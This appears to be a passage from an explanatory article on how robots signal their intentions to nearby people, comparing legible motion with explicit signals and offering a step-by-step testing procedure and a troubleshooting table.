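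Words only help people who know the language. Speech is hard to hear in a noisy factory, and in a quiet hospital ward everyone hears it, whether they need to or not. Text only works for someone who is facing the display and has time to read it. Lights are visible from further away, but people have to know what they mean. Vibrations can reach someone whose eyes and ears are busy, but only if they are wearing the device.

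Movement needs no extra equipment or shared language. It may also work on people who are barely paying attention, since the distracted pedestrians in the hallway still walked more smoothly when the robot signalled a side. But it depends on line of sight too. Dragan shows that an arm's exaggerated reach can be clear to someone opposite but much less clear to someone standing beside it. Her planner can correct this by evaluating the path from the observer's position. If something blocks part of the observer's view, the planner exaggerates the part of the movement that is still visible. When people are on several sides of the table, there may be no path that is clear to all of them, and a spoken word might be simpler.

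People keep reading a robot's movement even when it also gives a signal. Che and colleagues' model predicts that a person who receives the signal for "robot first" will believe it initially, then change her mind as she sees the robot slow down, though the team did not measure beliefs directly. A robot that displays "after you" but keeps creeping forward is likely to confuse people, even if the display scored well when tested separately.

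### A procedure for deciding

The evidence suggests working in this order:

1. Write down the fact people need and what they would do differently if they knew it. If nothing would change, the robot doesn't need to convey it.
2. Test the efficient movement first, with newcomers, in an arrangement as ambiguous as the robot will really face. Record an action that depends on the fact, such as which bin someone opens. If people act correctly and in time, leave the movement alone.
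3. If they don't, and movement can convey the fact, plan a clearer movement within a limit on its cost. Compare it with the efficient one, using enough people to detect the smallest improvement that would matter.
4. Add an explicit signal if people still misunderstand, if a mistake could injure someone, or if movement can't convey the fact. Choose the channel to suit the noise, the light, the languages people speak and where they will be looking.
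5. Check that the signal and the movement agree, and send the signal only when people are likely to be unsure.
6. Repeat the test where the robot will work, and again after a few weeks. Dragan expects people to need less exaggeration as they get used to a robot, although some situations will stay ambiguous however well they know it.

Some problems show up in the pattern of people's answers or behaviour before anyone complains.

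| Sign of failure | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| People answer either at once or only when the robot arrives | The middle of the movement is confusing | A tighter limit on exaggeration, then a forced guess halfway |
| People guess early but keep looking back | They aren't sure enough to act | A brief signal that confirms the goal |
| Many people are confident and wrong | The movement suggests a different goal | A search for accidental decoys, such as a swing to clear a chair |
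| People choose "neither goal" or ask whether the robot is broken | The movement is too strange | A more efficient path with an explicit signal |
| A signal works on video but not on site | Noise, glare, distance or a bad viewing angle | A second channel that doesn't share the problem |
| People understand a light only after an explanation | The code is unfamiliar | Words, or a colour with an established meaning |
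| People stop responding to a signal | The robot sends it when they don't need it | Signalling only in ambiguous situations |
| Results improve over the session for every kind of motion | People have learned the order of the tasks | A new random order in each round |
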